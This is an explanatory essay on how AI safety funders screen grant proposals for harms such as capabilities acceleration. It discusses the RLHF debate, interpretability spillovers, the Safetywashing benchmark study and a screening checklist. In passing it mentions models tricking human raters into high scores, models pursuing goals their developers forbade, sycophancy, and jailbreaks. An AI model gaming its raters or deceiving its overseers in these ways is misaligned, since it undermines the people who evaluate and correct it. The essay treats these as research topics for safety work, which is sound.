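# Screening AI safety grant applicants for capabilities acceleration and other net-negative effects

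## What funders screen for and who does the screening

Philanthropic funders pay for research, policy work and training meant to make advanced AI less dangerous. Some of that work could make things worse, for instance by helping AI companies build more powerful systems sooner, so grant evaluators look for possible harms as well as benefits.

Two researchers ask for $140,000 to spend a year building tests of whether an AI agent can run a machine-learning experiment from start to finish without help. They plan to publish everything, including the scoring code. They argue, reasonably, that governments and the public should know when AI becomes able to speed up its own development, and shouldn't have to take the developers' word for it. But a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general AI models) could download the tests the day they come out and train its next model to pass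 them, in which case the researchers would have helped build the skill that worries them.

Evaluators use several terms for these risks. Capabilities acceleration means making AI systems more capable sooner than they would otherwise have been. A capabilities externality is the part of a safety project's output that makes AI more capable, whether or not anyone intended it. In the invented case, that part is mostly the published tests and scoring code, and a private briefing to a government about the results would contribute far less. Downside risk is the chance that a project leaves the world worse off, rather than just achieving nothing. A project is net-negative if it does more harm than good compared with what would have happened without it. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether a project's overall effect is good or bad.

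Whether a grant does harm depends heavily on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. If the big companies already have better tests of their own, publishing the funded tests hardly speeds them up and still warns the public, so the grant looks good. If a more experienced team was about to build the same tests and keep them private, but gave up when it heard that someone else had the money, the grant looks bad. The application could be identical in both cases, so an evaluator who reads only the application can't judge the harm.

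### Failing and doing harm

If the two researchers lose interest after three months, the funder loses some money and nothing else changes. A funder can tolerate many grants like that as long as a few others succeed. The loss from a harmful grant isn't limited to the money spent. Such a grant can undo what other grants paid for, and the harm falls mostly on people who never saw the application.

Ordinary charity does harm too. For example, Scared Straight, an American programme meant to reduce crime, increased it. The example appears in two pieces from October 2018 that warned people in effective altruism, the movement from which several of today's AI safety funders came, about doing accidental harm. Wiblin and Lempel (2018), in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned that good intentions don't prevent such harm.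 80,000 Hours' notice announcing the guide, *New article* (2018), made the main argument, that neglected, large-scale problems are "precisely the problems where people can do the most damage", because whoever arrives first shapes the field's reputation, its early decisions and who else joins. Eleven days later, Dalton and Vollmer (2018) gave much the same warning to an audience in London in *How to avoid accidentally having a negative impact with your project*.

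Both pieces single out AI. Dalton and Vollmer named AI policy as an area where it is much easier to do more harm than good. In its current guide, 80,000 Hours treats global health as relatively safe and says AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area it recommends. It expects accidents where a field has no settled reputation, where people can't tell whether they are succeeding, where experts disagree and outsiders judge the field by its members, and where sensitive information can do damage. AI safety met all of these conditions in 2018. Dalton also argued more generally that a random change to something doing unusually well will tend to move it back towards the average. This argument is a weak guide to grants because they aren't made at random.

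By 80,000 Hours' reasoning, reputational damage and bad early choices matter less once a field is large and established, and AI safety is much larger than it was in 2018. Capabilities acceleration probably matters more now, because AI systems do a growing share of AI research and a given improvement in their abilities may therefore have a larger effect.

### The kinds of harm

Capabilities acceleration is the harm most particular to AI safety. Neither of the 2018 pieces lists it, because both were written for people in every cause and most causes have no comparable risk. In AI safety the useful knowledge and the dangerous knowledge overlap, because anyone who learns how a model works or where it fails has also learned something about how to make it better. How seriously an evaluator takes a few weeks' acceleration depends on how much they think safety research needs that time.

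An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who learns that a new technology could be used as a weapon, raises the alarm so that policymakers will act, and in doing so alerts people who want such a weapon. Newcomers are especially prone to this because they often don't know which facts are sensitive. An AI safety grant runs the same risk if it funds a paper on how to strip the safeguards from a model, because attackers can read the paper too.

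An attention hazard is a risk that arises from drawing attention to an idea or fact, even one already public. It is easy to miss, because "anyone can find this online" sounds like a complete answer. Plenty of facts are online and unnoticed, and a well-funded demonstration can change that. (Dalton and Vollmer use the same phrase for something else, the cost of a project that eats up senior people's time. Their case was Intentional Insights, a group whose spammy marketing kept staff at larger organisations busy trying to talk it out of harmful plans.)

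A scandal can damage the field's reputation, and 80,000 Hours gives the example of the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive had said he was practising effective altruism. Less dramatic causes are more common. Founders who pitch a half-formed idea to every rich donor they can reach make those donors less willing to meet the next person with a similar plan. Visible but mediocre work also does damage, since people tend to judge a field by its typical output. Vollmer thought small projects deserved particular care because the press can treat even a tiny one as representative of the whole community.

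A project can also crowd out a better one by taking its place, staff or money. The guide gives the example of a first-year medical student who starts first aid on an injured pedestrian, so that a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance doesn't. The student appears to help, but the patient gets worse care. 80,000 Hours says it had a similar effect when it announced research into how to do good with a career, and others in its community held off from starting anything like it. The most avoidable case is a project that somebody announces and then neglects, which deters others while no work gets done. A grant makes crowding out worse because it signals to others that someone is already filling the gap.

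Dalton and Vollmer disagreed slightly about how much to worry. Dalton pointed out that the people a founder asks for money or labour also judge whether the project makes sense, which acts as a check. Vollmer answered that this check is weaker when the founder is very persuasive. They agreed that none of this is advice against starting projects. New projects also build skills and show others what works, and an evaluator who counts the indirect harms but ignores the indirect benefits will reject too many of them. The guide raises a related concern, that the cautious people who least need the warning will be the ones who heed it.

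### The funders of 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives far more to AI safety than any other funder. It mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Longview Philanthropy instead advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants for them to make.

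The OpenAI Foundation is a new funder and could become the largest. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. It has since approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months across all its programmes and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026). Only part of this is for AI safety. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba described more than $130 million in nearly final grants from the programme he runs, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety.

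The OpenAI Foundation's endowment grows when OpenAI does well, which could make it harder for the Foundation to judge capabilities acceleration impartially. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI. All but one of the Foundation's directors also had a vote on the company's board in June 2026, as Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reported, and the Foundation then had no executive director. None of this shows that the Foundation screens badly, but it does make an outside check for capabilities acceleration more useful than usual.

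The other funders are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the S-process. Evaluators state how much they value each additional dollar to each applicant, and software divides the money accordingly. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka started in 2026, uses the same process for several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz. Manifund posts applications publicly and lets individual regrantors make their own decisions. It made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000 each.

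The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026. For years, the older fund was the place for unknown people with small, odd projects to apply. EA Funds, which ran it and now runs its successor, reports that the older fund made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. Coefficient's single grant to Resolution is more than four times that total. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's outgoing lead gave three reasons for the closure: other grantmakers had moved into the area, the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and the most exciting grants often created legal or reputational risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance goes to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million seeds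 the new fund.

The change also affects who screens applicants. The old fund relied largely on people who spent most of their week on AI safety work and evaluated grants on the side. Its lead doubts that full-time grantmakers easily develop deep views, since they spend so little time on technical work or building organisations. EA Funds has hired a full-time head anyway, partly because it hopes to reply quickly and reliably. The old arrangement has some advantage in spotting capabilities acceleration, because a working researcher is more likely to see what else a technique could do. But working researchers are also more likely to be friends or former colleagues of the applicants.

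| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | about 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | about $350 million, at the pace of the first half-year | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | over $130 million nearly final in June, including biosecurity and other areas | 2 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20 million to $40 million | 8 |
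| Lightcone Commons | did not yet exist | $15 million to $25 million in its first round | 2 |
| Manifund | $6 million | about $6 million | 1 |
| Transformative AI Fund | did not yet exist | about $1 million to start with | 1, with a second post open |

The staff numbers are rough figures for mid-2026 and include people who don't evaluate grants. Some of the sums overlap because some donors give through more than one of these bodies.

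### From first form to payment

Some projects never go through an initial application form because the funder comes up with them. Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation both look for gaps, sketch an organisation that would fill one, and then recruit a founder. The funder has therefore partly decided that the idea is good before any applicant exists, and the person who thought of it is badly placed to see its flaws. Somebody else has to check the idea for harm while it is still a memo.

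The two researchers do fill in an application form, which can ask what might go wrong and whether the funder may share the application with other funders. The Long-Term Future Fund asked for that permission, so when it closed, it could pass pending applications to Lightcone Commons. The first reading is quick and catches only obvious cases, such as a proposal to publish something clearly dangerous. The researchers' tests would pass it because they look like ordinary safety research.

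An evaluator can catch most kinds of harm during the investigation. For the tests, she would want to ask someone who has trained large models whether a company could use them as a training target, and ask other testing groups whether they have something similar under way, since neither answer is in the application. She can also change the project by asking the pair to keep the scoring code private and publish only results, shortening the grant, or making the second half of the money depend on a review. Dalton and Vollmer recommended this approach to founders in 2018, advising them to work out how to do a project well before deciding whether to do it. Many risky proposals have a safer version that keeps most of the benefit, but evaluators don't find it on a first reading.

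Next, someone has to approve the recommendation. At the OpenAI Foundation, the board does this. The foundation wants its first model-safety grantmaker to write internal documents that set out "risks, uncertainties, and downsides", according to its job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the investigator. The approver usually hasn't met the applicants, which helps because their charm is less likely to sway the decision. But approvers mostly see what the investigator chose to write down, so they will rarely catch a harm that the investigator missed.

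Before payment, lawyers and operations staff do a final check on whether the funder can legally make the grant and whether it could embarrass the institution. The Long-Term Future Fund's lead found himself adjusting what he would consider to fit these constraints. This check protects the funder, but the worst harms may not affect the funder. A grant to a respectable university group would pass even if the research gave every AI company a useful training method. After payment, the funder can influence the project mainly by withholding any remaining instalments or declining to renew the grant.

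### More money than hours

Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full-time in March 2026, by a loose estimate. With more than $1 billion going out this year, that is roughly $17 million to $33 million per person. Coefficient's commitments have grown about sixfold in two years, and it says staff time is now its main constraint. The OpenAI Foundation, which described its team as small, was still advertising for a head of grant operations in August, one of more than 20 posts it was trying to fill. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give.

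Coefficient has responded by shortening its investigations, moving decisions closer to the investigators and cutting steps that caused delay. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, to set up an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. Slow screening also does harm. If transformative AI is a few years off, a good project that waits six months in a queue loses a large part of its useful life, and new organisations need time to hire and plan that no later grant can make up for. Coefficient's grantmakers had seen plausible proposals fail or stall only because nobody was free to read them properly. This harm is easy to miss because nobody hears about the projects that didn't happen.

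The cautious reply is that saving time means dropping some checks. Reviewers can establish fairly quickly whether a team is good and its plan makes sense. To find out whether a company could turn the results to another use, or whether a better team has just dropped the same idea, they have to call people outside the application, and those calls are the easiest step to skip. Coefficient says it cut steps especially for grants clearly above its bar. That is sensible where the only danger is wasted money, but it is less reassuring about harm, because AI companies are most likely to use the work of strong teams.

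The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead recruits people with other jobs as evaluators for a month or two. If this works, the staff shortage is less severe than Coefficient's appeals for staff suggest. Otherwise, the Fund is distributing tens of millions of dollars on thin evidence. Coefficient answers that judging unsolicited applications takes much less time than designing a project and finding someone to run it. That is probably right, but it doesn't show how well either funder checks for harm.

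Outsiders have little information for comparing these funders. Giving What We Can, which assesses grantmakers for ordinary donors, had relied on two funds in this area since 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, and both are closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that it approached eight possible replacements for review in 2026, and that only one, which funds work on nuclear weapons policy, was ready.

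## Judging whether research would speed up AI capabilities

The Long-Term Future Fund once rejected an application that was full of buzzwords and endorsed by several members of the effective altruism community. After reading it closely and discussing it, the evaluators still couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making machine-learning models more capable. Linch, who had evaluated applications for the fund as a volunteer and occasional contractor, describes the case in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023). Linch changed details in some of the published cases and merged others, so this one may be a composite.

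If the project really was ordinary machine-learning research, a small grant would probably have sped up that enormous field very little, so the fund mostly avoided wasting money. A proposal is harder to judge when it would clearly help with safety but might also help a frontier AI company train a better model.

Grant reviewers can ask three questions about a proposal that might speed up AI capabilities. Would the research make AI safer in some way other than making models better in general? Who would use the results? Would those people have found the same thing soon anyway?

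Evaluators can rarely answer any of these questions from endorsements, but a phone call sometimes helps. In another of Linch's cases, an academic proposed safety research in an area that none of the fund's evaluators knew. Linch asked around until a respected scientist in a neighbouring field explained that the supposedly new approach was common there. When others are already doing the work, a grant is likely to do less harm, but its likely benefit falls just as much.

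### The National Science Foundation's exclusion

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, tried to screen out general performance improvements with a rule. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), an NSF call for proposals, offered $20 million over two years for research on making machine-learning systems safe. NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The call excluded proposals that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety", such as accuracy on standard tasks.

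This rule screens out the most obvious attempts to relabel capabilities research as safety research. For example, someone who wants to build a more accurate image classifier can't get a grant just by pointing out that accurate classifiers make fewer dangerous mistakes. Reviewers can also apply the rule using only the proposal.

A forum post announcing the call, *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, interpreted the sentence as excluding research with high capabilities externalities. A commenter objected that the wording is much narrower and excludes only work that improves safety by removing incompetence on standard measures. A project that increased a model's situational awareness (its knowledge of what it is and its circumstances) might still be allowed, as might a tool that helped capabilities researchers more than it helped safety researchers.

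The commenter was right. Once an applicant has shown a safety benefit that doesn't come mainly through standard metrics, the rule doesn't limit the accompanying capability gain. NSF required applicants to define safety for their system, state the conditions under which it holds and plan a rigorous validation, but it didn't ask them to measure any effect on general performance. The call even lists methods for "improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic" among the things that safety may require.

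NSF says it awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first round. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, these included foundational work on one branch of reinforcement learning and a new reinforcement learning framework. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, and AI companies use it heavily. These brief descriptions suggest that applicants could develop fairly general training methods without violating the exclusion, though they don't show that either project sped up AI capabilities.

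### Measuring safety against general ability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, had already proposed a stricter standard based on measurement. A safety project should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. In a more cautious version, the project should leave general capabilities roughly unchanged.

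They asked researchers to measure how much a method improves a specific safety metric, such as a model's accuracy under deliberate attack. They also asked them to measure how much the method changes an indicator of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard image-recognition test) or the score in Atari games.

The two numbers mean little without a baseline, because many safety measures improve anyway as models get better. One example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each extra point of ImageNet accuracy normally brings half a point of anomaly detection. A method that adds four points of accuracy and two of detection has then improved detection no more than the accuracy gain normally would, while one that adds two points of detection without changing accuracy has improved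 safety relative to capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika found that anomaly detection tends to rise with accuracy across image models, but that researchers can also improve it separately.

They named two popular safety goals that tend to fail the test. Training a model to satisfy user preferences makes it more capable because users prefer smarter models. Making a model more truthful is partly a matter of making it more accurate, which is plain capabilities work, so they advised researchers to work on honesty and calibration instead. (A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure.)

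Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that many neglected safety problems can be studied without building more advanced AI, and that the rest of the field will produce the capable models anyway. They were answering the objection from some researchers that studying the dangers of advanced AI requires building more advanced AI. Their answer still holds for most grant applicants in 2026, who can pay for access to very capable models.

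The criterion has two practical limits for a funder. First, it applies to finished work, while a funder has to judge a proposal. The funder can, however, ask for pilot results or require the grantee to report both numbers. Second, it measures only a method's effect on the model the researcher tests. A paper that leaves that model unchanged but gives someone at an AI company a good idea has a measured externality of zero.

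### The Safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2024) applies similar reasoning to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. It examines which safety benchmarks measure something separate from general ability. If a benchmark doesn't, a company can raise its score by training a bigger model and advertise the result as safety progress, which is the practice the title refers to.

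The researchers started with a table, B, in which the entry B_ij is the score of model i on capability benchmark j. The main analysis covered 26 chat models and twelve benchmarks, which included school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. The researchers rescaled each benchmark's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores would not count for more.

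Next they ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. This combination, PC1, accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. In other words, a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others. Applying the weights to a model's row gives a single number:

capability score of model i = (B · PC1)_i

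Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, for example, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on each safety benchmark, flipped the scales where needed so that a higher score always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety and capability scores. This compares how the two scores rank the models, with 100% meaning the same order and −100% the reverse. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark. They counted anything below 40% as low. As a check, they also correlated the safety scores with the computing power used in training, and mostly got similar results.

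| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long passages (used in oversight research) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Copes with text questions chosen to fool older models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people should prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
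| Answers graduate-level science questions (used in oversight research) | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resists human-written jailbreaks | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaves ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Doesn't echo the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

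Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked general ability. The benchmarks on which more capable models did worse are at least as useful to a grant evaluator. More capable models flattered users more and had more knowledge of weapons, so these problems get worse as the industry advances, and solving them takes deliberate work.

A research area's name was a poor guide to how closely its measures tracked capabilities. For example, two measures of calibration gave very different results. The Brier score averages the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and whether it was right. It combines calibration with a part that shrinks as the model gets more answers right, so a more accurate model gets a better score even if its calibration is no better. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone. An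 applicant who promises better calibration could mean either measure, so the evaluator should ask which.

The results also make the NSF rule look odd. It excluded all research on securing systems against adversaries, but resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) was among the properties least related to general ability.

Ren and colleagues listed grant applications among the causes of safetywashing, since researchers can describe capabilities work as safety work to please a funder. They also complained that people tend to accept work as safety research because a well-known safety researcher or team produced it. Either could explain why a buzzword-filled application has endorsements.

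The method leaves out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviour planted in a model) because those areas had no well-established benchmarks, so it doesn't cover much of the work that safety funders pay for. The sample is also small. With 26 models, chance alone would often produce correlations of up to about 39% in either direction, so the figures for jailbreaks and Discrim-Eval are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chance is unlikely to explain the strongly positive and strongly negative correlations. All the models date from mid-2024 or earlier, and correlations can change over time. For example, ANLI may once have measured something distinct but no longer did by the time of the study. Anyone using these figures for a decision would first need to recalculate them on current models.

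A more basic limit is that the study evaluates benchmarks, not the projects that funders pay for. GPQA scores rise with general ability across models, but a researcher can still use GPQA questions to test whether non-experts can get true answers from a model that knows more than they do. If the researcher keeps the model fixed and changes only the method of supervision, that correlation doesn't affect the result. Ren and colleagues didn't trust rules like this about how a benchmark is used, because later researchers tend to drop them, but a funder can at least require them in the work it pays for.

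Later work has supported the reasoning behind Safetywashing but complicated the measurement. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for technical safety grant applicants, asked for research on "competent violations", cases where a model skilfully pursues a goal that its developers tried to forbid. Open Philanthropy excluded hallucinations and honest mistakes because it expected them to fade as models improved. An evaluator can use this version of the Safetywashing argument as a rule of thumb, without any statistics.

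*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) covers one of the areas that Ren and colleagues had to leave out. It describes language models trained to work through concepts that people can understand, using amounts of computing power that varied a thousandfold. The models became more interpretable with scale, so a benchmark built on those interpretability measures would probably correlate with capability and look suspect. But the training method itself reduced performance slightly, by a fixed amount that didn't grow with the model. Anyone who rejected the project because of the correlation would have turned down a method that made models slightly less capable for the same computing power.

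### Training from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model learns to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it was a necessary step towards safe AI. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which had about 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022. Funders still argue about whether safety researchers should have developed RLHF.

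In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work by arguing that people have to build a simple method before they can learn how it fails. He also argued that more ambitious schemes, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, reuse its components. He thought the commercial effect was modest because a company could get most of the same benefit by training a model on examples of good answers. He also thought other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable.

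He also thought delay had drawbacks. If the public keeps underrating AI, progress is slower now but more abrupt when people catch up, and safety researchers get less time with the advanced systems they learn most from. His wild guess was that his own work, including his part in training early language models, accounted for a few tenths of a percent of AI progress, or brought powerful AI several days closer.

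Oliver Habryka, who later started Lightcone Commons, disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and attributed at least half of that to RLHF. He doubted that others would have done the same work soon. Anthropic, he said, was the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up its own RLHF system between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

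Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to talk to, and because most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. They would have noticed at the next big release anyway.

Part of the dispute between Habryka and Christiano disappeared once they compared units. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted an increase of that size and guessed that it would bring advanced AI forward by a week or two. He estimated that the whole ChatGPT release had an effect of one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money went more directly into building advanced AI than most investment did, and because he gave some weight to the possibility of a much worse race. If half of that effect is due to RLHF, his estimate for RLHF is at least four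 to eight weeks.

They were looking back at a famous product and knew well how it came about, yet the midpoints of their estimates for the release still differed about fivefold. An evaluator reading a proposal in 2017 could hardly have done better. The later section on weighing harm and benefit in numbers covers how to use such rough estimates.

New evidence came within weeks, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began behaving badly in public. Habryka argued that Microsoft had apparently trained it with the next-best alternative to RLHF, and that the result was commercially unusable. If so, RLHF mattered a great deal commercially. But Habryka was guessing from outside Microsoft about how the chatbot was trained. The direct comparison between OpenAI's own models was also inconclusive. Christiano saw only modest differences between a version with RLHF and one without, but OpenAI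 may also have trained the two on different data.

Another commenter put the replaceability argument to Christiano as a dilemma. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano answered that most research matters by making things happen sooner, and that a harmful effect still has to be weighed against the good ones. That is correct, but it conflicts with a habit Habryka had noticed among people working on RLHF, who played down the harm because someone else was bound to do the work, but also claimed that the work wouldn't have happened without them. An applicant who discounts the harm of their work on these grounds, but not the benefit, needs a reason. There may be one, for instance if AI companies were close to developing the commercial version and nobody was close to the safety follow-up.

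Christiano conceded that much of the follow-up research to RLHF, including debate, didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size. To produce interesting results, it needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to build RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. In 2017, an evaluator who fully accepted the case for RLHF as a foundation for later safety research could still have asked when that research would become feasible.

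By 2025, it was normal to fund this follow-up work. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered about $40 million for technical safety research, included studies of how models trick human raters into giving them high scores. Open Philanthropy also judged that the best available alignment techniques had failed to produce AI agents that reliably avoid unintended goals. Both sides can cite this, because RLHF did make its own failures available for study, as Christiano had hoped, but eight years later the field still hadn't fixed them.

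### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by looking inside it. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out the algorithms a network has learned. Safety researchers hope this will let them detect, for example, when a model is deceiving its users.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) described several ways interpretability research could speed up capabilities work. Making a network easier to understand might also make it more capable, although they knew of no case. A finding might inspire someone to design a better architecture. Good interpretability tools might let a company find out sooner whether training had taught a model the intended skill. They saw few signs of harm so far but didn't find that very reassuring, because they expected interpretability's safety value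 and capability value to grow together. The lack of harm may only mean that interpretability isn't yet good enough to help much with either. They also expected a handful of findings to account for most of the impact, so several harmless papers are weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

This sort of inspiration had already led to new architectures. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token (a word or piece of a word) with the ones before it. This works well, but the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. State space models need less computation on long texts because they carry forward a running summary, but they had performed worse on language. Researchers at Anthropic had found "induction heads" inside transformers, components that find an earlier appearance of the current token and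 predict that the token that followed it will come next.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) turned this finding into a diagnostic test in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. A small model reads a string of symbols and must recall which one came after a special marker. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models were bad at remembering what followed a particular event and at comparing distant parts of a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both, and it scored 100%.

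The improvement carried over to ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. H3 scored 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer of similar size and 24.9 for the older design that had done better on the diagnostic test. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer, scoring 19.6. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced a later state space model, also tested it on the induction task, using strings of up to about a million symbols.

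Commenting on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post about the H3 paper, Chan argued that the paper shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to the best models or kept working as models grew. He admitted that this was weak reassurance, since so few architecture ideas of any kind succeed and a single success could matter a lot.

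Another participant thought interpretability research was harmful overall. He argued that a general insight will mostly help capabilities research, because alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it. He wanted interpretability researchers to concentrate on narrower questions, such as how a model represents values. Someone else objected that if there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more may add little, whereas a first workable way to align them would be very valuable. The objection seems logically sound to me, but it supports interpretability research only if that research produces a workable way to align models.

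So far, interpretability research has mostly not improved safety. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a survey by an enthusiast, credits interpretability with H3 and several other model improvements, though the list is longer because it includes informal analysis of how networks behave. The survey gives no examples of success on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internal mechanisms played no part.

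Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether interpretability research speeds up AI capabilities. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, cite a finding that most papers citing interpretability research don't credit it with any change to training, architecture or evaluation, which suggests it has had little effect on capabilities. But they want the field to become more useful, including in ways that would concern a funder worried about acceleration. One of the five uses they recommend is designing architectures with less labour and computing power. They also praise a robotics project that used an interpretability method to select training data and got record results with a third of the data.

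*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning models, reports early successes in using a model's internal attention patterns to design the rewards for its training. The survey proposes using such findings systematically to improve training algorithms. This is a more direct route to capabilities gains than inspiration, and it leads to a kind of training that companies care about, although early results in research papers may matter little at a frontier company. The work on inherently interpretable models described earlier is evidence in the other direction, since those models performed slightly worse.

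A funder shouldn't treat all interpretability research alike. Hobbhahn and Chan thought foundational insights into how networks compute were the riskiest, tools for detecting something specific were less risky, and further examples of a known phenomenon carried very little risk. Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher whose views they published, cared more about which research people choose than about what they publish, and warned that secrecy could paralyse the field. He suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models.

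One contributor to their post thought that detecting deception properly might require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, and that anyone who could do that could probably also build much better models. If he is right, the most ambitious proposals are both the most likely to help with safety and the most dangerous to publish.

### A checklist and how it fails

An evaluator with a technical proposal in front of her can ask:

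- Would the safety measure improve anyway if the model simply got bigger?
- On the same model, with and without the method, what happens to general performance?
- Who would use the result first, and do they train frontier models or sell to people who do?
- What would those people use otherwise, and how much later would they have something as good? Does the same answer apply to the safety benefit?
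- If the safety payoff depends on follow-up research, can anyone do that research yet?
- Has someone who has trained large models, and who doesn't know the applicant, read the proposal?

Applicants will learn which answers evaluators want. The questions about measurement also put candid applicants at a disadvantage, because someone who tests for a capability gain and reports a small one looks worse than someone who never tested. Evaluators can reduce this problem by counting a missing measurement against an applicant.

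Even honest answers wouldn't have shown that the work on induction heads could speed up capabilities. It described existing models without improving them, and its obvious readers were other interpretability researchers. Nobody filling in this list would have named a group of Stanford academics interested in state space models.

RLHF would have done badly on the checklist in 2017, since it makes a model more useful in general and its first user was a company building frontier models. Habryka would presumably call that a success for the checklist. But a funder who turned the project down would also have delayed the research on debate and on tricking human raters that grew out of it. Neither Habryka's estimate in weeks nor Christiano's includes the value of that research.

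## Judging organisations that test, measure and forecast AI

An applicant who builds tests will do well on most of that checklist. Running a test doesn't change the model, so there is no gain in general performance to report, and the intended readers are usually governments and the public. The two researchers who want $140,000 for tests of AI agents could answer nearly every question honestly and look harmless, and only their answer about who would use the results first should worry a funder.

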